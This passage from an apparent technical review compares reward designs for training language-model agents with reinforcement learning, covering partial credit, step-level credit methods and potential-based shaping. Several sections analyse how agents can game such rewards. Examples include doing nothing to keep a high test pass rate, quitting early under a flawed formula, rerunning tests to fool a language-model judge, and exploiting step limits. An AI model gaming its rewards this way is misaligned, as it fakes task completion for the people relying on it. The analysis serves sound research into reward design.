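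The rule for lists compares each correct item with the closest item in the agent's answer. As described, it has no penalty for extra items, which may be why the trained agents included so many. They recovered 51–53% of the required elements, but only 41–44% of the elements they gave were correct. The study recommends smaller weights for format and process, and no process credit for answers that are completely wrong.

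*RubricSearch* (November 2026) separates partial from complete success. Each requested fact $k$ has a weight $w_k$ and a mark $z_k$ of 1 or 0, which give two results:

$$s = \sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad v = \prod_k z_k.$$

The agent trains on $s$ and a formatting reward. An optional bonus for using fewer resources applies only to fully correct answers ($v=1$), so the agent cannot earn it by stopping early with some facts missing.

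### Checkpoints in machine-learning programs

A program that trains a model may crash while loading the data or at the end, while saving its predictions. A reward based only on test performance gives both crashes the same score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (September 2025), Yang, He-Yueya and Liang had a separate copy of the language model insert messages such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the relevant lines of code.

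A failed program starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each message that appears when it runs. A valid submission gets its real test score instead, generally between −1 and 1. There are seven possible messages, so a failed program can score at most −9.3. The copy of the model that inserts the messages is not trained, because an agent that wrote its own messages could learn to print them without doing the work.

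In ablations on three tasks, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with the messages. Without them, one run on a plant-disease task never produced a valid program. But Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 tries, so the messages may not be enough on tasks where it produces none. The agent also writes each program as a single action, so correct data-loading code gets the same advantage as the bug that follows it.

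*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied milestone rewards to agents that revise their programs over many turns. The milestones are test scores reached by baseline methods of increasing complexity. The trained agents won medals on a set of Kaggle competitions 20–67% more often than agents with supervised training only. However, the two groups of agents differed in training method as well as reward.

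### Ranking failures by type

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (November 2026) trained a model to turn business problems, such as scheduling or routing, into code for an optimisation solver. The reward depends on how the code fails:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Returns the correct optimum | 1 |
| Runs but returns a wrong value | 0 |
| Describes an impossible or empty problem, or contains no usable code | −0.1 |
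| Has a syntax error or similar avoidable fault | −0.15 |

Training excludes attempts that cannot be judged fairly, such as those that exceed the solver's time limit or the response length limit. The report calls this masking.

Suppose all eight programs in a group fail. Four return a wrong value, two describe an impossible problem and two have syntax errors. The method subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about +0.06, −0.04 and −0.09, respectively. If one program succeeded and the other seven returned wrong values, the success would get an advantage of +0.88. If all eight programs fail in the same way, the scores still provide no training signal.

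The ablation used 93 hard problems, with eight samples for each:

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88% | 46.24% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 25.54% | 47.31% |
| Failure tiers | 34.40% | 49.46% |
| Failure tiers and masking | 35.89% | 51.61% |

Adding the tiers raised single-try success by nearly nine points but eight-try success by only two, which suggests that the tiers mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The tiers do not measure how close a program came to the right formulation, so a correct formulation with a syntax error scores below a badly wrong one that runs. Because the model writes its solution in a single turn, the experiment provides evidence about missing signals in groups where every attempt fails, but little about useful steps in long attempts.

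### When test pass rates mislead

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026), in *CodeLift*, found that training quickly collapsed when partial credit was the raw share of a software project's existing tests that passed. One cause is that most of these tests check existing features and already pass before the agent changes anything.

Suppose a coding agent's reward is the fraction of tests that pass. Of 100 tests, 95 already pass and the other five check the requested fix. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.95. An agent that passes four of the five new tests but breaks six old ones scores 0.93, so doing nothing earns the higher reward. The score can also misrepresent progress when many tests check the same feature or when easy tests outnumber hard ones.

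CodeLift groups tests that the same patches pass and fail, where a patch is an agent's set of changes. It also groups patches with identical test results. If $d_g$ is the share of patch groups that fail test group $g$, the weight of that test group is

$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}.$$

Tests that every patch passes get no weight. If the two patches in the example are the only kinds in the group, both now score 0.25, so the attempted fix no longer gets a lower reward than doing nothing, but it doesn't yet get a higher one either.

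Xu and colleagues compared the rewards on two sets of real software issues:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified, one try | SWE-bench Pro (Python), one try |
|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Pass rate, balancing old and new tests | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| Pass rate, weighted by current difficulty | 34.45% | 19.50% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

On the first benchmark, the two adjusted pass rates did no better than a strict pass-or-fail reward. CodeLift did better, but it uses more than a single graded score. It also scores earlier versions of the code, saved when the agent ran its own tests, so useful edits can get more credit than later edits that break something.

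### Which tasks allow graded results

Partial credit works best when a result has parts that a program or judge can check separately, such as the entries in a table of facts, the items in a list or the features of a piece of software. Someone must also know those parts in advance. Researchers who generate their own questions can save the hidden entities each answer depends on, but an ordinary user's question usually comes without such a record.

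Partial credit also requires the final result to preserve the partial work. In the orchid task, the list of bookmarks looks the same whether the agent found the article or scrolled aimlessly. A check on the final state cannot distinguish these attempts, so the designer needs milestones or a judge that reads the trajectory.

Partial credit is harder to assign when the parts of a task depend on each other. Someone filling in a table can use four correct facts out of five, but a purchase fails if one of the five fields in the payment form is left blank. In an optimisation problem, leaving out one constraint can change the entire solution, so the share of correct constraints may be a poor measure of the answer's quality.

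## Remedies that keep the final-outcome reward

If a designer cannot divide a task into parts in advance, they can keep the final-outcome reward and change how training applies it to each step. Most of the methods below start from one score per attempt but differ in how they treat the steps of a failed attempt.

### Shrinking the penalty

Wu and colleagues turned their measure of useful searches into a training method called CalibAdv. Each search has a correctness score $c$, which is the share of its documents that the best attempts at the same question also retrieved. CalibAdv leaves positive advantages alone and reduces negative ones:

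$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1-c) \quad \text{if } A < 0.$$

In a group of five attempts with one success, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.5. If a search in a failed attempt returns three documents and two of them are in the pool, the advantage for that search becomes −0.17. If all three are in the pool, it becomes 0. The final answer keeps the full −0.5.

An agent could exploit this rule by repeating a good query, since each repetition would also avoid the penalty. CalibAdv therefore sets $c$ to zero when the reasoning behind a search closely resembles that of an earlier search in the attempt, or when the search returns more than one document that an earlier search also returned.

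The rule never turns a penalty into a reward, but it changes the balance within a group. Suppose all five attempts begin with the same search, and one has an advantage of +2 while the other four have −0.5 each. Under standard GRPO, the advantages for that search cancel, because 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. CalibAdv removes the four penalties, so the search gets a total of +2, although the group contains no evidence that it is better than any other search. This probably helps keep good searches from becoming less likely, but it could also make the agent too likely to repeat its usual opening.

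CalibAdv has two other parts. One stops training on the tag that opens the agent's reasoning. The other separately adds up the positive and negative advantages at the final answers within each group, then scales the positive ones so that the two totals are equal in size. If the negative advantages total -3 and the positive ones total 2, each positive advantage grows by half.

Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B and also tried two substitutes for the correctness score:

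| Training method | Average F1 on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.15 |
| No training on the opening tag | 52.63 |
| The same, with smaller penalties on probably correct searches | 56.25 |
| The same, with balanced final answers (full CalibAdv) | 56.70 |
| CalibAdv, but halving every negative search advantage | 55.1 |
| CalibAdv, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring each search | 56.74 |

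The full method gained 7.55 points, and nearly half of that came from the opening tag, which has nothing to do with useful searches. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its training collapsed early. Its score comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, while the other versions trained to the end.

Smaller penalties added 3.6 points. The halving experiment helps to show how much of this came from knowing which searches were right, because it halved every penalty without judging any search. It scored 1.6 points below full CalibAdv. Wu and colleagues did not test a version with full penalties and balanced final answers. If balancing adds 0.45 points whether or not the penalties are reduced, that version would score about 53.1. Halving the penalties would then add 2.0 points, and judging the searches another 1.6. By this estimate, a little over half of the benefit came from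 reducing every penalty by the same proportion.

The judgement helped more on tasks that needed more searches. CalibAdv beat uniform halving on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 2.3 points on the four that need several searches and 0.8 points on the three that usually need one. But the control does not match the total amount of penalty removed, and CalibAdv may have removed more than half. A cleaner test would give both versions the same average reduction.

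Judging the searches more accurately seems to add little. The version with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge did no better than document matching, though each training step took 67% longer and the run needed three times as many GPUs. Unlike a judge, document matching cannot score searches in groups where every answer is wrong, so CalibAdv does not reduce the penalties on searches in those groups.

The method also helped two smaller models. Average F1 rose from 49.64 to 52.26 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 44.75 to 51.34 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

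### Protecting the probability of good attempts

Deng and colleagues left the penalties as they were and tried to limit the damage they do to similar correct responses. Their method, LLDS, is the added loss term that prevented collapse in their experiments. It applies only to attempts whose advantage is zero or positive. For each token $k$ of an action, let

$$\Delta_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(k) - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(k),$$

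which is positive if the token has become less likely. The penalty for the action is then

$$\begin{cases} \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k) & \text{if } \sum_k \Delta_k > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an update changes the log-probabilities of a three-token query by +0.10, −0.05 and −0.08. The query as a whole has become less likely, so the penalty is the sum of the two decreases, 0.13. If the first token had gained 0.20 instead, the query would have become more likely overall and there would be no penalty. Training averages these penalties over all the tokens and, in most runs, adds the average to the loss with a weight of 0.2.

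The condition on the whole action gives the agent some freedom to reword a query. When Deng and colleagues dropped this condition and penalised every token whose probability fell, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset answered 32.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 33.2% for the standard version.

LLDS does not directly reduce the penalty on a useful search in a failed attempt. It helps if a successful attempt contains the same search or a similar one, because the added term then counteracts the penalty. The term also covers attempts with an advantage of zero, including every attempt in an all-fail group, so it preserves what the agent already does whether or not it works.

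This became a problem with the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had come to make one search per question. LLDS kept training stable, but the model still made one search per question. Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection on the words of the final answer until the agent averaged two searches per question. The average score rose from 0.360 to 0.440 overall, and from 0.240 to 0.372 on questions that need several facts.

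### Stable training against denser rewards

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with LLDS answered an average of 48.3% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks. Tree-GRPO, the best competing method with step-level credit, reached 43.9%. Deng and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are enough once training is stable.

Their comparison mixes figures from several projects. They took the GRPO and PPO baselines from Search-R1, whose set-up they followed, and the figures for the CriticSearch method from its own paper. The Tree-GRPO scores are identical on all seven benchmarks to those in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), so they appear to be copied too.

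The projects' baselines differ considerably. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4%, so Tree-GRPO improved on it by about 1.5 points. Deng and colleagues used GRPO figures of 35.0% for the base model and 39.6% for the instruction-tuned one. Differences in set-up could therefore explain most of a 4.4-point gap between two methods from different projects.

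Wu and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they retrained the competing methods on their own data with the same search system. LLDS reached an average F1 of 54.70, Tree-GRPO 52.47 and standard GRPO 49.15. The order is unchanged, and LLDS leads Tree-GRPO by about two points. CalibAdv scored higher than all three, but Wu and colleagues both designed it and ran the test.

Wu and colleagues got no usable checkpoint when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with LLDS, which they attribute to the added term restricting exploration too much. Deng and colleagues report training the same model successfully with LLDS, even without the special treatment of final answers. The two teams used different training questions, and Wu and colleagues used half the learning rate, so the failure may depend on the settings. It still suggests that the method needs tuning for each model.

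### Branching from a shared state

Tree-GRPO assigns credit to individual steps by having several attempts share the same beginning. The agent first makes a few complete attempts at a question. The algorithm then picks random steps in those attempts, and the agent generates a new continuation from each. Two initial attempts with two new branches each give six attempts in total, using roughly as much compute as four separate ones.

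Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the attempts in the same tree and one with all the attempts at the question. The within-tree advantages sum to zero, so if all the branches share a first search, the within-tree comparison neither rewards nor penalises that search overall, apart from the effects of length. It rewards or penalises the steps after the branches split.

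On questions that need several searches, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.8 with ordinary GRPO. With tree sampling, it scored 33.8 when Ji and colleagues compared attempts only across the whole group, and 36.8 when they also compared attempts within each tree. So about two of the five points came from having more attempts for the same compute, and three from the comparison within trees. That comparison was unreliable by itself, and training on it alone collapsed when each tree had only three attempts.

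Branching requires the agent to return to an earlier point, which is easy with a stored conversation but often impossible on a live phone. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using states that recur by chance. Its method, GiGPO, collects all the actions the agent took from the same state, such as a page or room, across a group of attempts. It assigns each action the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining, and compares this value with the average for that state. It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

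In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent in the WebShop simulator reaches a page of search results. It opens the wrong product, goes back and opens the right one, which completes the task. In another attempt, the agent goes to the next page of results and fails. All three actions start from the same page, and GiGPO ranks opening the right product first, opening the wrong product second and going to the next page last. GRPO would give both product clicks the same credit.

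GiGPO separates the steps of successful attempts better than those of failed ones, because discounting a final reward of zero still gives zero. Two actions taken from the same state in failed attempts therefore get the same step-level penalty, even if only one was useful. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the ADMIRE team) illustrates this problem with the household task of heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Two failed attempts reach the closed cabinet. One opens it, and the other repeats the command to go there. GiGPO can penalise both actions equally.

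### Letting one attempt's success count for another

Two methods from 2026 judge an action by the state it leads to, using evidence from every attempt in the group. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, introduced GraphGPO, which merges the attempts into one map. States are points on the map and actions are arrows between them. The algorithm finds the smallest number of steps $d(s)$ from each state to the goal, even if the route combines parts of different attempts. An action that leads to state $s'$ earns

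$$\omega^{\,d(s')+1},$$

where $\omega$ is a discount below 1. If no known route leads from a state to the goal, its distance is one more than the largest known distance. GraphGPO then compares the actions from each state with one another and adds the GRPO advantage.

PGPO (Potential-Guided Policy Optimization), the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, uses averages instead of the shortest route. The potential $\Phi(s)$ of a state is the mean discounted reward over all visits to it. A step earns the change in potential,

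$$\delta = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with the actual final reward in place of $\Phi(s')$ at the last step. PGPO compares this with the other steps from the same state. It multiplies the result by $\beta(1-p)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings, and adds GiGPO's step-level advantage. The correction is therefore weaker on tasks that the agent usually completes.

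A small example shows how the methods differ. Three attempts at the orchid task start from the same home page:

1. The first opens a category page, opens the article from there and taps the bookmark icon. It succeeds.
2. The second searches and goes straight to the article, then taps the share icon and runs out of time.
3. The third scrolls once and gives up.

The first two attempts meet at the article and part there. With discounts of 0.9 and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, the total advantages for the steps from the two shared pages are:

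| Step | Attempt | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page: open the category | Succeeded | +1.41 | +2.83 | +1.37 | +2.20 |
| Home page: search | Failed | −0.71 | −1.41 | +0.54 | −0.65 |
| Home page: scroll | Failed | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.91 | −1.55 |
| Article: tap the bookmark icon | Succeeded | +1.41 | +2.41 | +2.41 | +1.67 |
| Article: tap the share icon | Failed | −0.71 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −1.67 |

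GiGPO doubles the penalty on the search, even though the search was the quickest way to the article. GraphGPO makes the search more likely, because in the first attempt the article was one tap from the goal. PGPO still penalises the search, but less than half as much as the scroll, because it counts both visits to the article, only one of which ended in success. GraphGPO counts only the successful one.

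Scoring failure as −10 instead of 0 would also break the tie between the search and the scroll under GiGPO, but only because discounting shrinks the penalty for earlier actions, whether or not they were useful. The search was the second-to-last action in its attempt, so its discounted score would be −9, against −10 for the scroll. If the third attempt had scrolled ten times before giving up, the delay would raise its first scroll's score to −3.9, much better than the search's.

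### Results, and what counts as the same state

Cheng and colleagues compared three of the methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The figures are success rates:

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 83.3% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
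| WebShop, 7B | 75.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| Sokoban, 3B with vision | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came with GiGPO, which cannot separate useful from useless actions taken from the same state in failed attempts. Separating them may matter more in successful attempts there. Cheng and colleagues found that early in training, 22.0% of steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65.3% of steps in successful attempts made none. By that count, undeserved credit was more common in successful attempts than undeserved blame was in failed ones.

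All three step-level methods need at least one success in the group. Without one, GiGPO's discounted rewards are all zero, GraphGPO's map contains no goal and PGPO's potentials are all zero. PGPO gives its correction the largest weight in these groups, but with pass-or-fail rewards the correction is zero.

Cheng and colleagues also tried collecting new attempts, up to ten times, whenever the attempts in a group had all succeeded or all failed. This raised GiGPO's success rate with the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 90.9% to 96.4% on ALFWorld and from 73.8% to 81.3% on WebShop. Both gains are larger than those from switching to GraphGPO. However, the extra attempts take time, and collecting attempts was already the slowest part of training. The step-level calculations take almost no time by comparison. Feng and colleagues measured about half a second for GiGPO's in a six-minute training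 iteration.

The methods work best where states recur and are easy to recognise. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of GiGPO's state groups contained only one visit. A search agent's context includes every document it has read, so two attempts seldom share a state once their first searches differ. A search agent that Wu and colleagues trained with GiGPO averaged only 1.28 searches per question and an F1 of 47.79, slightly below standard GRPO's.

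Treating different situations as the same state is also risky. PGPO matches states by the exact text of the current observation. In the mug task, the agent reads the same words at the closed cabinet whether or not it is carrying the mug. A successful run that reached the cabinet with the mug would then raise the potential of reaching it without the mug. GraphGPO has a similar weakness if its state descriptions leave out what the agent is carrying, since it could construct an impossible route to the goal. This problem doesn't arise in Sokoban because the whole puzzle is visible, which may be why GraphGPO's lead was largest there.

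### Reusing failed attempts

Another option is to change the goal after a failed attempt so that the attempt counts as a success. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, for robots that receive a reward only when they reach a target. If an arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the attempt is still an example of how to push a block to that place, so the algorithm stores it a second time with the block's actual position as the goal.

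For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to rewrite the instruction to match what the attempt achieved, as vivo AI Lab does with some of its phone agent's failures. Rewriting can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, which methods based on shared states cannot do. It requires a model that can accurately describe what the attempt achieved, and it doesn't help when the agent only scrolled.

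Attempts with rewritten instructions suit supervised training better than GRPO. Supervised training requires only good examples, whereas GRPO relies on the probabilities of the agent's actions. Those probabilities no longer match the instruction, because the agent was responding to the original one and might have acted differently under the new one. Training on many easier tasks could still teach the agent to stop early, unless training also includes completed examples of the full task.

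Ji and colleagues group this kind of replay with methods that encourage exploration, which they consider a minor problem for language-model agents because pretraining gives them strong prior knowledge. That is reasonable for tasks the agent sometimes completes, but when it almost never completes a task, failed attempts are nearly all it has to learn from.

An agent can also learn from a stronger model's failures. The usual practice is to train an agent on an expert model's successful attempts and then on the agent's own successes. The expert succeeds mostly on easier tasks, so the hard ones drop out of the training data. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) therefore added beneficial actions from the expert's failed attempts and excluded actions that might do harm. Their method does not penalise an action for being part of a failed attempt. The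 resulting agent succeeded on 62% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for training on successes alone.

Contribution-weighted GRPO, from April 2026, instead treats all the steps of a failed attempt alike, on the grounds that it is unclear which of them to blame. In successful attempts, it divides credit according to each step's contribution. Most of the misplaced credit in Cheng and colleagues' step counts was in successful attempts, which gives this approach some support.

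Comparing attempts can sometimes show which step was at fault, however. In the orchid example, one attempt succeeded from the article page and the other failed from it, which suggests that the tap on the share icon caused the failure, not the search. Without such a comparison, a designer can still treat all the steps of a failed attempt alike and penalise them less, as Wu and colleagues did when they halved every negative search advantage.

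## How rewards for partial progress can mislead an agent

Suppose an agent can order a product from either of two online shops. In the first, it always reaches the payment page, 80% of the way through the task, but the shop does not accept its card. In the second, an unreliable search page stops it from making any progress 30% of the time, and it completes the order the other 70%. A user would want it to choose the second shop.

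ProgRM's rewards for an attempt add up to the final progress estimate minus the initial one. If progress starts at zero, the agent therefore receives 0.8 every time at the first shop and 0.7 on average at the second. An agent trained only on progress would learn to use the first shop, even though it never completes an order there. A final score would be 0 for the first shop and 0.7 for the second.

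Many methods add progress rewards to a final score instead of replacing it. With a final score of 1 for success and a weight of $w$ on progress, the agent earns an average of $0.8w$ at the first shop and $0.7(1+w)$ at the second. The first shop gives the higher reward only if $w$ is above 7, which no sensible designer would choose. But if the second shop works only 10% of the time, the first gives the higher reward whenever $w$ is above about 0.14. Designers use partial credit mainly for tasks that agents rarely complete, and there even a small weight can give a higher reward to a path that never succeeds.

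However, the agent might be able to learn to pay at the first shop with another card, in which case reaching the payment page reliably would be good preparation. Whether progress rewards help or mislead therefore depends on whether the agent can learn the remaining steps.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers met this problem long before language-model agents. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly.

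Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each situation $s$ that might, for example, estimate progress. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. Adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. With no discount, a bicycle that rides in a circle gains as much potential as it loses.

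The theorem has a condition that matters for agents, whose attempts always end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an attempt of $N$ steps. If the original rewards total $U$, the new total is

$$U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent stops. In Grześ's example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent prefers the end state with a reward of 0.

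Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of steps. The same page keeps its normal potential in attempts that continue past it. For the failed orchid attempt, in which the agent searches, scrolls, opens the article and scrolls again, the rewards become:

| Step | Estimated progress | Progress reward | Reward with zero final potential |
|---|---|---|---|
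| Search | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scroll | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the article | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scroll, attempt ends | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Total | | 0.50 | 0 |

The last step cancels all the progress rewards from the attempt. This also happens in a successful attempt, which still totals 1 because its final score is 1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal carries a reward, every attempt that misses the goal then gets the same return. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, so it loses the guarantee.

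If the discount is ignored, ProgRM's reward has the form of potential-based shaping, but it does not meet the condition that the last potential be zero. Setting it to zero would give every attempt the same total, because ProgRM has no separate final score. A designer would have to add one before the condition could be useful.

Rewards that meet the condition can still guide individual steps, but how much of that guidance reaches the agent depends on the training algorithm. Standard GRPO uses only the total reward for each attempt, so the extra rewards have no effect, and a group of attempts that all fail still gives no signal. An algorithm that credits each step with all the rewards from that point on gives the failed attempt's four steps 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.50, so opening the article gets the same credit as the first scroll. Each figure is the final score minus the potential before the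 step, so the potential acts as a baseline and cancels out of the average update.

The search and the opening of the article get positive credit only if the algorithm gives nearby rewards more weight than distant ones, as PPO does when $\lambda$ is below 1. If the potential is the estimated chance of success, the shaped reward equals the $\delta_t$ that PPO already computes. A good value network therefore has much the same effect as potential-based shaping.

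ADMIRE, StainFlow and BlueLM-GUI don't meet the theorem's conditions because they let failed attempts keep their partial credit. This lets ADMIRE and StainFlow learn from groups of attempts that all failed, but none of the three methods guarantees that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one that finishes the most tasks.

### When stopping early scores more than finishing

BlueLM-GUI's score for a whole attempt also favours short attempts, because it averages the share of necessary sub-goals reached with the ratio of necessary sub-goals to steps. vivo AI Lab says this ratio measures how many of the agent's steps were needed, which suggests a maximum of 1, but the published formula has no cap. The description of the reward includes no bonus for finishing.

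For a task with five necessary sub-goals, the formula gives these scores:

| Sub-goals reached | Steps taken | Score as published | Score if the second ratio cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

As published, the formula gives its highest score to an agent that quits after one step. A cap prevents this, but unfinished tasks can still score higher than finished ones. An agent that stops one sub-goal short after ten steps scores higher than one that finishes in twenty, the most the system allows. An agent that reaches four sub-goals directly and then gives up also scores higher than one that finishes with two wasted steps.

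The judge's separate ratings of each step might penalise a premature stop, but they cannot do so when the agent stops after one step. Each step's rating is compared with the average for the same attempt, so in a one-step attempt the difference is always zero.

The agent's success rate rose during reinforcement learning, so it did not learn to quit at once. This may be because the software includes a cap that the formula omits, or because the agent seldom quit early enough to discover the reward for doing so. With a cap, a bonus of 0.5 for finishing would be enough to rank every completed attempt above every unfinished one, because completed attempts score more than 0.5 before the bonus and unfinished ones score less than 1.

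Bonuses for speed can do harm even when the agent must also succeed. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents from the same starting point, with four different rewards, to gain administrator rights on simulated Linux machines. After 1,000 training steps, the agent rewarded only for the outcome succeeded in 83% of 100 test runs, while the agent that also received a bonus for using fewer rounds succeeded in 75%. Adding the bonus to a reward that already included a cost term lowered success from 87% to 79%.

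The agents had learned to try familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work. This was often quick on the training machines but less reliable on new ones. The effect appeared late in training. At their best checkpoints, all four versions scored between 87% and 90%.

### Whether a failed attempt should ever be reinforced

*CoRPO*, from November 2025, objects to partial credit for a different reason. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO still makes the least bad ones more likely. In one early training batch, 18% of attempts failed but had a positive advantage.

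In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to check answers to coding or maths questions. It read two candidate answers, rated each, and scored 1 or 0.5 for preferring the correct one. It scored −1 for a tie or a mild preference for the wrong answer, and −2 for a strong preference for the wrong answer. In one group the average score was −1.125, so a response that wrongly preferred the second answer and scored −1 got an advantage of +0.125.

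Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, the method that the paper proposes, stops the baseline from falling below the lowest acceptable score:

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \text{group mean}).$$

Here the threshold is 0, so the mistaken response gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group's average rises above the threshold, the method works like GRPO and scores good answers relative to one another.

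The method did slightly better on the kind of question the model had not practised and slightly worse on the kind it had. The table gives average accuracy over 16 responses to each question:

| Training questions | Test questions | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

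These differences are small, and the guarantee is weaker than it looks. When every group on a task averages below the threshold, the baseline is constant and cancels out of the average update. Before normalisation and clipping, CoRPO's average update therefore still favours mild failures over severe ones, as GRPO's does. Individual updates do differ, because each one pushes down the probability of everything the model has just tried, which may encourage it to explore.

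That push can be harmful for agents. If CoRPO's threshold were full completion, every step in an all-fail group would get a negative advantage, including the search that found the orchid article. With pass-or-fail scores, GRPO would give those steps an advantage of zero. Wu and colleagues also blamed an excess of negative updates for the collapse of their search agents.

The paper limits its argument to tasks where correctness is objective and the scores among failures are poorly calibrated. Both conditions hold for the answer checker. A response that scores −1 gives a wrong verdict with less confidence, and it need not contain any step towards the right one. The same reasoning applies when a language model assigns partial marks inconsistently, or when an unfinished task leaves the user worse off, as a half-completed bank transfer might.

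Partial credit is easier to justify when a failed attempt contains steps that successful attempts also need, a program or careful judge can recognise those steps, and the agent succeeds too rarely to learn from successes alone. In ADMIRE's ablations, the base reward for failed attempts mattered most. This supports reinforcing some failed attempts, though the ablations cover only one method on phone tasks.

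CalibAdv protects useful searches from penalties without encouraging the agent to repeat any failed attempt. However, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

### Rewards for repeating useful-looking actions

If each action that looks useful earns its own reward, an agent can collect more reward by repeating the action. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes this risk for coding agents whose reward depends partly on a language-model judge. One condition the judge checks is whether the agent repeatedly tries to fix a problem and test the result. An agent could run the same test command several times without changing any code, and the judge might score this as persistence.

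The paper's defence is a set of automatic checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. Each step gets 0 if it passes and −1 if it fails. Because the checks never give a positive reward, an agent cannot earn reward by passing them, but it could still find a trick they do not cover.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials instead. It gives coding agents credit for finding the relevant files and for making failing tests pass. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has read it. Each file keeps the highest value it has reached, so reading it again adds no credit.

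When an agent breaks a working feature, it loses potential, which it can then regain by repairing the damage. The method also passes a little credit back from later steps, but if the agent makes the repair on the next step, the step that did the damage recovers at most 18% of the loss.

Failed attempts keep the reward for their partial progress, so the guarantee from 1999 does not apply. However, the weights for files and tests total only 0.25, compared with 1 for solving the task. Ignoring the credit passed back, a route that reliably reaches 80% of the potential earns more on average than an all-or-nothing route only if the all-or-nothing route succeeds less than 16% of the time.

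For agents that build a whole software project, Cui and colleagues count passing tests and limit each step's change to a gain of three or a loss of six. This prevents one edit from dominating the reward, but it also means that gains and losses may no longer cancel. An agent that broke 100 tests in one step would lose six points, and could then earn 100 by repairing them three at a time. Limits on single steps can therefore reopen a loophole that potentials had closed, though an agent may never discover it.

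### Requiring a correct result, or reducing the extra reward

A common defence is to reward good behaviour only when the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and rewarded its tool use only if its final judgement was right. This worked better than two simpler choices: the model searched too much when its tool use was rewarded regardless of the final judgement, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

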